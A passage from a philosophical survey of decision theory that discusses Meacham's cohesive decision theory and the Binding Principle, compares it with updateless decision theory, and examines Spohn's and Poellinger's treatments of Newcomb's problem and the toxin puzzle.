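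Meacham adds a chance that each step sets off some involuntary steps in random directions, so being nearer to Aleppo makes the man more likely to end up there, whatever he intends. Without this addition, one might doubt that his credence would rise, since he can foresee turning back. If he could bind himself, he would pick a city and walk straight to it, so the Binding Principle would excuse CDT here too.

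### The comparison with mixed acts

Meacham rejects the principle by comparing it with an older defence of CDT. In reply to the Damascus case, some philosophers allowed the man to perform *mixed acts*, such as letting a coin decide where he goes, provided that the chances are independent of how each ordinary act would turn out. This tends to remove the instability. One could then say that problems which arise only for agents who cannot perform mixed acts do not count against CDT.

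Meacham objects that adding mixed acts changes the problem. In the original, Death almost certainly finds the man, whereas a coin that Death can't predict gives him an even chance of escaping. He would be better off with the coin, but that doesn't excuse a rule that gives bad advice to someone without one. Omniscience would also help, yet nobody ignores a rule's bad results for agents who lack it. Likewise, Eve faces a different problem if she can bind herself, and how well she would do then doesn't excuse the rule's advice when she can't.

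A defender of CDT or EDT might appeal to "ought implies can" and argue that it is unfair to hold a bad result against a rule if no rule could avoid that result without binding. Meacham accepts this, but argues that it doesn't help CDT or EDT, because other rules avoid the bad result without binding. McClennen's resolute choosers can stop taking pieces if they have planned to. Meacham also constructs a rule, cohesive decision theory, under which an agent does what she would have wanted to bind herself to do.

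His rule permits Eve to stop but doesn't require her to. That is enough for his argument, because the complaint against the standard rules is that they require her to continue. A similar reply to the older defence is that EDT is stable in the Damascus case even without mixed acts, so a defender of CDT can't say that every rule is unstable there.

### Does the comparison hold?

A difference between mixed and binding acts strengthens Meacham's case. Tossing the coin gives the man a chance of survival that he would not have by choosing either city, whereas binding acts, by definition, lead only to outcomes that the agent could have reached through her ordinary choices. Eve can already take ten pieces and decline the rest, so it is harder to blame her expulsion on a lack of options.

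Arntzenius and colleagues can answer that she never controls the whole selection at any one moment. She decides about one piece at a time, much as each adviser does, and each decision is the best she can make given the others. Their objection to norms for whole sequences doesn't apply to Meacham's rule, which prescribes a particular act at each moment. But Meacham still needs a reason to judge that act by the strategy it belongs to when she can't now settle the rest of the strategy, and his case against the Binding Principle doesn't provide one.

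Someone persuaded by the story of the advisers could also give up the Binding Principle and deny that Eve's expulsion is a counterintuitive result. Meacham leaves room for this disagreement. He says the bad results count against the standard rules but should be weighed along with other considerations, and that one of those rules may still be the best available.

Schwarz accepts the comparison with mixed acts but draws the opposite conclusion. He has argued elsewhere that ideally rational agents must be able to randomise, and he is sympathetic to the idea that they must also be able to bind themselves. On this view, Eve's trouble shows that she falls short of the ideal. Schwarz attributes the same view about binding to Arntzenius and colleagues, but they write that lacking the ability is *not* a deficiency in rationality. Schwarz's view faces an objection that Meacham raises about mixed acts,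 that people want to know what agents like themselves should do with the abilities they actually have.

Arntzenius objects that chance devices create "a different decision situation", and Meacham uses the same premise against binding. Arntzenius could consistently accept this premise and still hold that Eve does nothing irrational. But he can't both defend her with the Binding Principle and use the betting case to answer the taunt about wealth, because the principle excuses EDT's losses in that case.

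His main argument against EDT would still hold, because Mary has already typed her choice by the time her valuation reverses, so she has no later decision that a commitment could bind.

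## Meacham's cohesive decision theory

Meacham introduced *cohesive decision theory* as a counterexample to the Binding Principle. It prescribes the acts an agent would have wanted to bind herself to at the outset, and it keeps agents like Eve out of trouble when they can't bind themselves. One such rule is enough to reject the principle. Meacham discusses the theory mostly in one long footnote. He thinks it is interesting in its own right but does not endorse it.

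### The formula

A comprehensive strategy assigns an act to every decision problem the agent could face, where a decision problem consists of her current credences, her current utilities and the acts open to her. Meacham defines the cohesive expected utility of a strategy as

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) · iu(w), summed over all worlds w.

CS is the proposition that the agent follows the strategy. Her initial credences are *ic*, and her initial utilities are *iu*. ic(w : CS) is her initial credence in the world w, supposing she follows the strategy. The colon is a placeholder, as in the formula for ordinary expected utility. The evidential version conditions *ic* on CS, and the causal version images it on CS. The agent finds a strategy with the highest total and performs the act it assigns to the problem she now faces.

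Meacham points out that cohesive decision theory requires no more willpower or foresight than standard decision theory does. Unlike McClennen's resolute choice, it therefore works even if the agent had no advance warning and made no plan.

Two decision problems matter in the transparent-box game, one in which the agent is certain that the large box holds a million and one in which she is certain that it is empty. This table shows the evidential value of each strategy if the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time about people who always make the same choice.

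| If she sees a million | If she sees an empty box | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | Take one box | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take one box | Take both | $1,000 |
| Take both | Take one box | Meacham excludes this strategy |

Her initial credence that the box is full, conditional on her following the strategy, is 0.99 in the first row and 0.01 in the second. The figures are averages over worlds where she plays the game, and her initial credence that she would ever play it may be tiny. A low credence shrinks every difference between the strategies by the same factor, so their order stays the same. She takes one box, even if she can see the other $1,000 and could take it too.

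The third row depends on an assumption about the predictor. If the agent would take one box on seeing a million and both on seeing none, either prediction would come true. Meacham assumes that the predictor is stingy and leaves the box empty. A generous predictor would fill it, and this strategy would then earn $1,000,000 and be the best of all. A commenter under *Coherent Care*, Abram Demski's recent essay defending UDT, thinks one should obviously take both boxes on seeing an empty one, but that policy earns only $1,000 if the predictor is stingy.

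Isaacs and Levinstein stress that a cohesive agent takes one box because doing so conforms to a hypothetical earlier plan, not because it is good news. That is true of her final step, but in the evidential version of the theory she picks the plan because following it would be good news.

### Why Eve may stop but need not

In Satan's Apple, a strategy of taking the first *n* pieces and then stopping is worth 1 − 1/2ⁿ. No strategy is best, so Meacham again permits any that comes close enough to the upper limit of 1. If "close enough" means within a millionth, Eve must take each of the first 19 pieces, since skipping even one would leave her more than a millionth below the limit. The twentieth piece is worth slightly less than a millionth, so some permitted strategies leave it out.

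From the twentieth piece on, Eve may either refuse or accept. She can accept piece 1,000 because stopping after 1,000 pieces is a permitted strategy, and she can then accept piece 1,001 because stopping after 1,001 is also permitted. Each acceptance agrees with some permitted strategy, although no permitted strategy has her accept every piece. Eve can therefore follow the rule at every step and still lose the Garden.

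One could repair this by adding a fixed way of choosing among permitted strategies, much as Dai's UDT1.1 has every copy of an agent break ties in the same order. If Eve always used the permitted strategy with the fewest pieces, she would stop after the twentieth. She would get the same answer each time she applied the rule, so she wouldn't have to remember a plan.

### How evidence still counts

Meacham argues that an agent who ranks strategies by her initial credences still uses what she has learned, because her current credences are part of her strategy's input and so affect which act it prescribes.

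Suppose she starts out 60 per cent confident of rain, and a forecast is equally likely to raise her confidence to 90 per cent or lower it to 30. Carrying an umbrella lowers her utility by 4 whatever the weather, and getting wet lowers it by 10.

| Strategy | Cohesive expected utility |
|---|---|
| Always carry the umbrella | −4 |
| Never carry it | −6 |
| Carry it only when 90 per cent confident of rain | −3.5 |
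| Carry it only when 30 per cent confident of rain | −6.5 |

Under the best strategy, she does the same thing an ordinary expected-utility maximiser would do after hearing the forecast. The two agents act differently only when what she would do in one situation affects, or is evidence about, what she gets in another.

Meacham's strategies take the agent's states of mind as inputs, whereas Dai's algorithm takes a record of what the agent remembers and perceives. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* likewise describes such theories as suited to problems where the payoff depends on one's behaviour given any kind of sense input. The difference is small for an agent who updates perfectly, because her credences include certainty about what she has observed. It matters more for agents who reason badly. Suppose an agent initially expects that after three drinks she will be 99 per cent confident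 of driving home safely, and that one such drive in ten would end in a crash. Her best strategy prescribes taking a taxi whenever she is in that overconfident state, even though her credences at the time make the taxi look like a waste of money. Unlike standard decision theory, cohesive decision theory can therefore correct for biases that the agent foresaw.

### The version with current utilities

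Two agents can have the same current credences, utilities and options and still get different advice from the first formula, because they started out differently. That takes the rule outside the standard form, to which Meacham had suggested limiting the Binding Principle. He therefore gives a second version that stays within it:

CoEU₂(CS) = Σ cr(icᵢ) Σ icᵢ(w : CS) · u(w)

The outer sum runs over every set of credences the agent might have started with, and cr(icᵢ) is her current credence that she started with the set icᵢ. The inner sum runs over worlds, and *u* is her current utility function.

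Schwarz's game, Newcomb's Revenge, provides an example. Its demon rewards people who would take both boxes in the *ordinary* Newcomb's problem. Suppose an agent is 60 per cent confident that she initially thought the ordinary game twice as likely as the revenge game, and 40 per cent confident that she thought the reverse. With perfect predictors, and counting only worlds where she plays one of the two games, her strategies for the ordinary game have these values:

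| | If she thought the ordinary game likelier | If she thought the revenge game likelier | CoEU₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $667,000 | $334,000 | $533,800 |
| Take both boxes | $334,333 | $667,667 | $467,667 |

She takes one box. If she then found an old diary that made her think the second column more likely than the first, she would switch to taking both. So the second version is not fully updateless, because what the agent learns about her own starting point changes how she ranks strategies.

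The choice of utilities matters for anyone whose values change. Meacham describes an agent who at first values only the happiness of sentient beings and later values only money. Under the first version, she should keep promoting happiness after she stops caring about it. Under the second, she should switch to collecting money.

The second version also gives Ulysses poor advice. Before he sails, the best strategy by his current utilities is to sail past the sirens unrestrained, listen, and go home, so he leaves the ropes off. The song then changes his utilities, and the best strategy by the new ones is to stay, so he never gets home, just like the naive chooser.

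### A strategy for every possible agent

Meacham sees cohesive decision theory as a way of coordinating what one person does at different times, and he sketches an extension that coordinates different people. A *global* comprehensive strategy, GCS, pairs every possible agent with a comprehensive strategy. Its value is

GCoEU(GCS) = Σ cr(oupᵢ) Σ oupᵢ(w : GCS) · u(w).

Here *oup* stands for the objective ur-prior, the credences that anyone with no evidence ought to have. The agent may be unsure what these are, so she averages over the candidates. Meacham assumes a single correct set of ur-priors because otherwise someone would have to decide whose priors to use. Each agent then performs the act that the best global strategy assigns to her.

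In the game that led Dai to revise UDT, two copies of an agent get $10 each if they pick different options. A global strategy can assign option A to one copy and option B to the other, provided that both copies break the tie between the two winning assignments the same way.

The formula is much less helpful to people who want different things, because *u* is the utility function of whoever is deciding. Suppose you and I are strangers, and each of us can pay $10 to give the other $100. By my utilities, the best global strategy has you pay and me keep my money, so I keep it. You keep yours for the same reason. Neither of us gains anything, though we would each have been $90 better off if we had both paid. Dai's UDT1.1 has a similar limit.

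### What the causal version supposes

According to Meacham, his rule prescribes the acts that an agent would have bound herself to if she had been able to. In the causal version, however, the formula can prescribe different acts. Binding oneself is an early event that may influence a later prediction, but the formula contains no such event. CS is only the claim that the agent *acts* in a certain way, and most of those acts come after the prediction.

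Suppose that in the transparent game the agent's initial credence that the large box will be full is one half. On the usual causal understanding, the nearest worlds where she acts differently have the same past, including the same prediction. Imaging on "she takes one box whatever she sees" therefore leaves the probability at one half, so that strategy is worth $500,000 and always taking both is worth $501,000. Taken literally, then, the causal formula favours two boxes. If it is instead taken as a guide to what she would have bound herself to, she images on an act of binding at the start of her life, before the predictor examines her. The prediction changes with that act, so always taking one box is worth $990,000 and always taking both is worth $11,000.

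Meacham does not resolve this. He notes that his rules lead to one-boxing in the transparent game, but he claims this only for their evidential versions. Isaacs and Levinstein describe the theory as recommending whatever you would have wanted to bind yourself to at the beginning of your life, before anyone made any predictions. Their description would settle the matter, but Meacham's formula does not include the condition that no one has made any predictions yet.

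Greene finds a related difficulty when the initial credences are those of someone with no evidence, who doesn't know what time it is. Suppose a predictor examines the agent at noon on July 1, 2017. By causal standards, one-boxing is the better strategy if the agent is located before the examination, and two-boxing is better if she is located after it. Let *q* be her evidence-free credence that she is located before the examination. With a nearly perfect predictor, one-boxing gains her about $999,000 in the first case and costs her $1,000 in the second, so it is better only if *q* is above 0.001.

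It is hard to say what *q* should be. If she gives equal credence to every day of an 80-year life, she should take one box when the prediction comes after roughly her first month and both boxes when it comes earlier. Greene thinks such credences are vague or impossible to specify. He adds that the theory's advice would vary with the date of the prediction, even though one-boxing would remain the most profitable rule to have.

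In the philosophy thesis *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett draws on Greene's work to argue that Meacham changed the wrong thing, because one-boxing in Newcomb's problem is favoured by a view from an earlier time rather than one from less evidence. Barnett's alternative, policy-based causal decision theory, adds the agent's policy to a causal diagram as a common cause of her act and the prediction. The policy stands for the earliest physical thing that implements her way of deciding, such as a program's original source code. The agent asks what would follow if that policy were different. Because the policy comes before the prediction, she takes one box without having to work out how likely it would be, given no evidence, that she is living before July 2017.

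This removes the ambiguity about when the strategy starts to have effects, but Barnett's agent must still decide without conditioning on what she has observed during her lifetime.

No causal version helps if the predictor acted before the agent existed, because nothing about her could have influenced him. Greene accepts this. He thinks an experiment on such a case would measure the effects of whatever produced the agent (he calls it an "agent generator"), not how rationally she decides.

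### Two tests for the two versions

The evidential version takes one box in all these cases, no matter when the prediction was made. Greene wants a theory that one-boxes in Newcomb's problem and also permits smoking when smoking is harmless and a gene causes both smoking and cancer. He rejects the evidential version because, he argues, it gets such medical cases wrong. He also argues that it is unclear whether the causal version one-boxes in Newcomb's problem.

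Greene's verdict on the medical case may not hold if the gene works only by giving people a desire to smoke. An agent's desires are part of her utilities, which are part of the decision problem that her strategy takes as input. The gene then affects which decision problem she faces, but not which strategy she follows. Conditioning her initial credences on "smoke if you want to" leaves the gene as likely as before, so smoking comes out better for those who want to. The tickle defence of EDT relies on the agent noticing her desire, whereas this argument relies on her strategy taking her utilities as input.

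The reply fails if the gene also makes people more likely to smoke *given* their desires and beliefs, because following a smoking strategy would then be evidence of the gene. Greene's example specifies only that a condition tends to cause both smoking and cancer, not how it does so.

### Why obey credences you no longer have?

Several people have objected to Meacham that an agent should do what seems reasonable by her current credences, not by credences she has given up. He answers that this objection is hard to state without assuming what it is meant to prove. If "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by current credences, the critic has assumed standard decision theory. If it means doing what cohesive decision theory prescribes, then an agent who follows that theory is already doing what is reasonable by her current credences. If the critic wants a reason to believe the theory,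 Meacham's is that it gives intuitively correct advice in cases where the standard theories don't.

The complaint has force even though, as the reply shows, it isn't a proof. A woman looking at a million dollars in one box and a thousand in another knows everything relevant about their contents. She can grant that neither theory contradicts itself and still want to know why a state of ignorance should settle what she does. Meacham's appeal to intuition is weakest here, because he himself lists one-boxing in the transparent game, the verdict that makes cohesive agents rich, among his theory's counterintuitive consequences.

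Schwarz has a related objection. Someone who has bound herself to one-boxing makes no decision when the boxes arrive, but carries out her plan like an automaton. It can be rational to turn oneself into such an automaton. However, an agent who never did so still has a decision to make, and Schwarz denies that she can rationally *decide* to take one box. The fact that she would have bound herself to take one box does not by itself give her a reason to take it.

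One could look for that reason outside decision theory. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, a forum post, suggests treating such choices as something like cooperating with your past self. On this view, a cohesive agent leaves $1,000 behind because her earlier self would have wanted her to. This makes the behaviour easier to understand, but it requires an earlier self who actually held the credences in question.

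Meacham also counts it in favour of his rules that they recommend themselves, though he cautions that he had defined self-recommendation only for rules of the standard form, which the first version lacks. A further problem is that the rule passes this test almost by construction. An agent who always ranks strategies by one fixed set of credences and follows the top one will approve of her actions by those credences, whatever they are. The test therefore gives no reason to prefer her initial credences to any other fixed set.

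### Which credences count as initial?

Meacham considers three interpretations of *ic*. The simplest is that *ic* is the agent's actual first set of credences, but he finds this uncomfortable because nothing seems to make her first credences more important than her last ones. He prefers to treat *ic* as her ur-priors. Objective Bayesians think everyone should have the same ur-priors, whereas subjective Bayesians allow them to differ from person to person. Dennis Whitcomb suggests the third interpretation, that *ic* represents the initial credences of an ideal subject in the agent's situation. Her own early mistakes would then no longer affect what she should do.

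The choice makes a practical difference. Suppose an agent comes into existence already certain of what is in both transparent boxes. If her first credences count, no strategy can appear to affect whether the large box is full, so she takes both boxes and probably gets $1,000. Meacham defends the EDT agent in this position by saying that she never expected one-boxing to make her rich, and the same defence is available here. But an agent who looks into the boxes one second after coming into existence would take one box and probably get $1 million. It is hard to see why a one-second delay should matter so much.

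If ur-priors count, both agents set aside what they know about the boxes and take one box. This is a good reason to favour ur-priors, but it strengthens the complaint about obeying old credences. Nobody has ever been without evidence, so the agent isn't cooperating with any past self. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, another forum post, makes a similar point about updateless choice in general. An agent who decides to become updateless should do so relative to the credences she has *at that time*, and a sure loss judged from an earlier standpoint is irrelevant if she never occupied that standpoint. An agent who accepts this will bind herself from now on, but has no reason to act as though she had done so before she knew anything.

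Cohesive decision theory also relies on ur-priors that an agent has little basis for choosing. Whether a cohesive agent takes one box in the ordinary Newcomb's problem depends on whether she initially thought that problem more likely than Newcomb's Revenge, and the break-even point is almost exactly equal odds. Schwarz says that we can't tell which game is more likely without more information about the world, and someone with no evidence has no such information.

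### The alcoholic at the bar

Meacham's other example of a counterintuitive consequence is the alcoholic who would enjoy an evening at the bar if he didn't drink. Suppose going without drinking is worth 5 to him, staying at home 0, and going and drinking −50. He is 90 per cent sure that he would drink if he went. Going has an expected utility of 0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 50 = −44.5, so under standard decision theory he should stay at home.

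A cohesive agent compares strategies by supposing that he follows each one. "Go and don't drink" is worth 5, more than staying at home, so he should go. His 90 per cent credence that he will drink doesn't count against that strategy, because he isn't following it in any world where he drinks.

Meacham offers no reply. A defender could say that the rule never permits the drink, so the bad evening results from breaking the rule. That is true, but it is little help to someone deciding whether to leave the house. The defender could also say that if the craving will overpower him, "not drinking" isn't among his options at the bar, so no strategy can include it. This gives the right advice if he has lost control, but not if he could refuse and very probably won't.

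Like the ambiguity in the causal version, the problem arises because the formula supposes that the agent *acts* as the strategy prescribes. If it supposed that he *adopts* the strategy early in life, his adopting it could influence predictors, and he could still expect to break it. UDT also allows for lapses, because Dai's agent estimates what would happen if his algorithm returned certain outputs, and can take into account that his body might not carry them out. But if the lapse at the bar comes from the algorithm itself, a UDT agent has the same trouble as a cohesive one.

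### Success as a justification

Greene gives the most developed account of what could justify a rule like Meacham's. He groups it with the proposals of Gauthier and McClennen as *success-first* theories, which aim to connect rationality more closely with doing well. He motivates them by saying that it would be odd for rationality to be a handicap. If people have the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, those who tend to do best should be the most rational.

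Meacham proposes to test decision rules much as a pharmacist tests drugs. The theorist imagines a setting in which the real chances match the agent's beliefs about her situation, then compares the average results of agents who use different rules there and have unlimited powers of calculation. The payoffs may depend on what the agents do or are predicted to do, but not on which theory they hold. This excludes, for example, a demon who kills everyone who follows CDT, because those deaths would not show whether CDT is a good theory.

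By this standard, Greene thinks Meacham improved on his predecessors. Gauthier proposed that an agent should carry out the plan that had the highest expected utility at some earlier time, but did not specify the time. McClennen chose the time when the agent actually made a resolution, and Meacham replaced the actual resolution with a hypothetical one. Greene suggests that functional decision theory may avoid the remaining problem about timing, since its agents consider what their decision function returns rather than where they are in time.

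However, his argument supports only the part of Meacham's theory that compares whole rules or strategies instead of single acts. It gives no reason to compare them by ur-priors. Greene's experiment starts at the point where an agent could adopt a rule, so it sets aside what happened after that, such as the filling of the boxes. Ur-priors also set aside everything the agent knew before that point.

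The experiment can even favour strategies that Meacham's definition leaves out. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) compares rules for Newcomb's problem that leave the choice to chance. Let a rule take both boxes with probability *p*, and let *q*(*p*) be the chance that the predictor then expects two boxes. The average payoff is

1,000 · *p* + 1,000,000 · (1 − *q*(*p*)).

The best rule is to always take one box if *q* always rises more than a thousandth as fast as *p*, and to always take both if it always rises more slowly than that. Otherwise, a mixture can be best. For example, if *q*(*p*) = *p*², the best rule is to take both boxes once in 2,000 games, which earns 25 cents more on average than always taking one. Meacham's strategies assign a single act to each decision problem, so they can't include this rule unless using a chance device is one of the agent's options.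 The gain is trivial here, but the example shows that "do what the most successful agents do" and "follow the best comprehensive strategy" are different instructions.

Schwarz doubts that one can say which agents are the most successful, because he considers Newcomb's Revenge no less fair than the original game. Greene rules out problems that reward agents for their theory, but this doesn't exclude the revenge game, because its demon responds to what people would do in another game, whatever their theory. Greene can reply that he judges a rule within one decision problem at a time, and he suspects that no rule is best in every problem. Meacham's agent has to weigh the problems against each other, so the question of her initial credences arises again.

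### What UDT adds

Cohesive decision theory has two of UDT's three components, since it evaluates whole strategies and, at least in the first version, does so using a fixed prior. The evidential version fits the definition of updateless EDT in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, with *ic* as the prior and states of mind in place of observations. The causal version is a form of updateless CDT. An agent who follows the evidential version pays in Counterfactual Mugging, and one who follows the causal version pays only if she takes CS to mean that her strategy was in place before Omega's prediction.

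Meacham's theory has no counterpart to logical dependence. Correlations usually make up for this in the evidential version, but the causal version has no substitute when the predictor acted before the agent was born. A UDT agent can still treat that prediction as depending on her choice if the predictor worked out what her algorithm would return.

Because Meacham leaves this component out, he also doesn't need a theory of logical counterfactuals. He can use conditional credence or imaging, which philosophers had already worked out in detail, whereas Dai had to rely on an unspecified mathematical intuition.

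The two theories also represent values differently. Meacham assigns a utility to each world separately and adds the results. Dai assigns utilities to whole lists of histories, so an agent can care about how events in different world programs relate. The agent might, for instance, want a good outcome in at least one world program but care little about getting it in several. Assigning utilities to single worlds can't express that preference.

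## Spohn's argument that the decision causes both the act and the prediction

The causal version of Meacham's theory has trouble with Newcomb's problem because its formula contains no early event that could influence the prediction. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, proposes the agent's own decision as that event. If she decides early enough, her decision can cause both the prediction and her later act, and ordinary causal reasoning then favours taking only one box.

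Spohn had defended two-boxing since 1976. Like other causal decision theorists, he answered "why ain'cha rich?" by saying that the game rewards irrationality, until that answer began to sound self-pitying to him. He still wanted to keep causal decision theory. He thinks the toxin puzzle makes his point more clearly than Newcomb's problem does.

### Deciding at noon or before midnight

In Spohn's version of the puzzle, a scientist offers the agent $10,000 if by midnight tonight she intends to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make her ill for a few hours. A "cerebroscope" checks whether she has the intention, and the reward depends only on its reading. The difficulty is again how she can intend to drink the toxin when she knows that by noon she will have no reason to.

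Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, rules out the easy ways of winning the money. The agent is not allowed to hire a hitman to kill her if she doesn't drink, or have a hypnotist implant the intention. She also can't plan to form the intention tonight and drop it tomorrow, because someone with that plan doesn't intend to drink. Kavka concludes that intentions are only partly voluntary, because our reasons for acting limit what we can intend, much as our evidence limits what we can believe.

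Spohn's solution separates an act from the decision that causes it. In the toxin puzzle, the act is drinking the toxin. The decision is a state of mind, a complex of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention. It occurs at its own time and can have effects besides the act. People's intentions often show in their faces and gestures before they act, for example. Spohn says that his whole argument depends on the possibility of such side effects. He calls a causal diagram that includes the decision a *reflexive decision graph*. The toxin puzzle has two such graphs, depending on when the agent decides.

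| | What leads to the illness | What leads to the reward |
|---|---|---|
| She decides at noon | decision → drinking → illness | brain reading → reward |
| She decides before midnight | decision → drinking → illness | decision → brain reading → reward |

Suppose she would pay $200 to avoid the illness. If she waits until noon tomorrow to decide, the machine will already have taken its reading, and deciding to drink will leave her $200 worse off whatever the reading was. If she decides before midnight, deciding to drink earns her $10,000 but makes her ill, so it is worth $9,800, while deciding not to drink is worth nothing. The scientist asked for a decision by midnight, so Spohn holds that she should decide tonight to drink. At noon she then drinks without further thought.

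For Spohn, being decided includes refusing to reconsider, so someone who expects to decide again at noon has not yet decided. He grants that people do change their minds. A woman may sincerely promise to marry a man and firmly refuse him two weeks later. Her first decision was still a real one, provided she did not expect to decide the matter again when she made it.

This agent behaves like McClennen's resolute chooser, who also drinks the toxin. Spohn needs no special rule about keeping to plans, because he counts only the effects of deciding. But he does need people to be able to decide in this strong sense. In support, he points out that we often go to bed with a plan and carry it out in the morning, or settle a holiday months ahead. In such cases the reasons for the act usually still hold when the time comes, whereas in the toxin puzzle they have gone. Spohn's agent has to be a little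 like Kavka's "strange people", who never release themselves from promises they make to themselves. Kavka allows that promising yourself to drink could work if you were one of them, but he stipulates that you are not.

### Three causal diagrams of Newcomb's problem

Causal decision theorists accept that the agent's act and the prediction are correlated, but they leave the correlation out of their calculations because the act can't influence the prediction. The correlation still needs an explanation. According to a principle due to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, if two events are correlated and neither causes the other, they have a common cause. The accounts below differ about what the common cause is. In each of them, the act and the prediction together determine the payoff.

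| | What causes the act | What causes the prediction | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CDT | left out | left out | Both boxes |
| Eells | unknown factor → decision → act | unknown factor → prediction | Both boxes |
| Spohn | decision → act | decision → prediction | One box |

Ellery Eells developed his account in *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982). As Spohn describes it, some unknown earlier factor affects both the predictor and the agent's beliefs and desires, and it can influence her act only through those beliefs and desires. She knows her own beliefs and desires, so once she has taken them into account, her act gives her no further evidence about the unknown factor or the prediction. Taking both boxes is then worth $1,000 more to her than taking one, as under standard CDT. The reasoning resembles the tickle defence of EDT.

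Spohn's "almost shamefully simple" proposal is that the decision is the common cause of the act and the prediction. Suppose that deciding on one box makes the predictor 99 per cent likely to expect one box, and deciding on both makes him 99 per cent likely to expect both. Then the expected value is $990,000 for deciding on one box and $11,000 for deciding on both. EDT gives the same figures, but here they measure what the decision causes. Even a very slight influence would be enough, since deciding on one box is better if it raises the chance of a full box by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

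Eells's point about self-knowledge seems to apply here too, because an agent who knows what she has decided learns nothing more about the prediction from her act. Spohn agrees that she knows her decision but says that this knowledge plays no part in making the decision. In his formal theory, the agent chooses using a simpler diagram that leaves out the decision and has an arrow from the act back to the prediction. He calls backward causation absurd and attributes the arrow to a common cause that the simpler diagram omits.

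### Smoking, genes and desires

Spohn uses smoking to show which correlations he thinks an agent should act on. In the familiar case where a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, he agrees with other causal decision theorists that a person with the desire should smoke. He then imagines that the desire itself causes cancer, by some route other than smoking. In that case, he says, a rational person should not have the desire, and hence should not smoke.

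We can test this with the utilities from the earlier version of the gene case, where smoking adds 1 and cancer subtracts 10. Suppose the desire raises the chance of cancer from 0.2 to 0.8.

| | Chance of cancer | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Has the desire and smokes | 0.8 | −7 |
| Has the desire and abstains | 0.8 | −8 |
| Lacks the desire and abstains | 0.2 | −2 |

She is much better off without the desire. But if she already has it and it has done its damage, abstaining only deprives her of the pleasure of smoking. She has a reason to abstain only if abstaining goes together with losing the desire, or never having it. Similarly, in Newcomb's problem, once the decision has influenced the predictor, taking the second box as well would add $1,000. Spohn's argument therefore requires that the decision and the act go together. This is easier to believe of decisions than of desires, because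 by his definition someone who plans to decide on one box and then take both has not decided on one box.

### Committed without having considered the matter

The toxin puzzle explicitly requires an early decision, but in Newcomb's problem the agent may first hear of the game when the boxes are in front of her. Spohn calls this the misleading part of the story. He says that she may start deliberating only then, but that her rationality had committed her to taking one box all along, and deliberating reveals this commitment to her. The predictor had presumably noticed how consistently rational she was. Spohn compares the commitment to the belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which most people hold without ever having considered the question. He admits that this sounds strange and may be the weak part of his account of Newcomb's problem, but insists that it is the only one.

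The comparison with beliefs is only partly helpful. Our other beliefs about polar bears settle where we think they live. The agent's rationality is supposed to settle her commitment, but philosophers disagree about whether a rational person takes one box. Someone who has always found the case for two-boxing convincing seems to have been just as steadily committed to taking both boxes.

Suppose someone committed to taking both boxes reads Spohn's paper while standing in front of them. By the paper's standard, her commitment was a mistake, because it led the predictor to leave the opaque box empty. But a new decision would come too late to change that. Spohn says that someone in the toxin puzzle who decides only at noon should not drink. By the same reasoning, the committed two-boxer should take both boxes, and so should someone who finds that she had no commitment either way. The argument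 justifies a committed one-boxer in taking only the opaque box, but it doesn't seem to give anyone else a reason to do so.

Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, also defend one-boxing and offer what they call a friendly amendment. They think it is artificial to place the whole decision at the time when the predictor examines the agent. On their view, a decision is an extended process whose first stage is the common cause of the prediction and the act. The agent can change her mind several times during this process, because the predictor picks up signs of where it will end.

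They compare this process to a golf swing. The ball has left the club before the follow-through, so a golfer with an injured shoulder might reason that she should stop swinging just after impact. The ball is already flying well or badly by then, and stopping protects her shoulder in either case. But golfers who try this hit poor shots, because nobody can swing properly while preparing to stop. Viger and colleagues argue that, similarly, someone who is going to take both boxes will already have made the wrong impression on the predictor.

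Unlike a golfer between impact and follow-through, the agent in front of the boxes has time to reconsider. The amendment also makes the common cause look more like Eells's unknown factor. If the first stage of the process is only a tendency the agent had before she made up her mind, she can ask what she now knows about it and take both boxes for Eells's reasons. Viger and colleagues reply that a rational decision process is a single unit and can't be interrupted in this way. They also hold that if a one-boxer who won the million had taken both boxes, the opaque box would have been empty. Lewis's version of CDT rules out such claims about how the past would have differed, so their defence of the package departs further from standard CDT than Spohn intended.

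A commenter on the forum post *Reflexive decision theory is an unsolved problem* objects that Spohn assumes people can really precommit without arguing for it. A past resolution is only one influence on a later choice, so someone who resolves today to do the dishes tomorrow may still not do them. Another commenter replies with a short program that checks whether it has already stored a decision for its situation and calculates a new one only if it hasn't. This shows that precommitment is coherent and easy for a machine, but not how often people manage it. It also doesn't help an agent who has never heard of Newcomb's problem and so has stored no decision about it.

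The University of Konstanz describes a later project of Spohn's in which the agent also chooses when to decide, and may commit early or wait as long as possible. In 2012 Spohn wrote that he knew of no general rule for problems with several decisions. In *Reflective choice* (2025), he proposes a rule for agents whose decision situations change.

### Poellinger's non-causal link

Poellinger (2012), in *Concrete Causation*, agrees that the agent should take one box but rejects Spohn's argument for it. Poellinger objects that the common cause adds an assumption missing from Nozick's story, that the agent is predisposed to choose as she does, and that it turns making a decision into discovering an inclination that was already fixed. This seems a fair description of what Spohn says about Newcomb's problem, but not of what he says about the toxin puzzle, where the agent knows about the offer before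 midnight and can make up her mind in time.

Poellinger also suspects a regress. If the backward arrow in the simpler diagram stands for a common cause, and that cause is again the agent's decision situation, the same question seems to arise about that situation's own diagram. Spohn has a good answer. He gets the simpler diagram by deleting the decision from the fuller one, so the backward arrow stands for a cause already in the fuller diagram, and he doesn't need to look for another.

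In *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, Poellinger (2013) proposes an alternative, which he presents as more intuitive and closer to Nozick's story. It connects the act and the prediction with an undirected link that represents knowledge instead of causation. Each determines the other, as a temperature in Celsius determines the same temperature in Fahrenheit, and the link remains when the agent imagines intervening to set her act. She therefore expects the opaque box to be full if she takes only that box and empty if she takes both. Because the link is to her final act, it doesn't matter how late she decides or how often she changes her mind.

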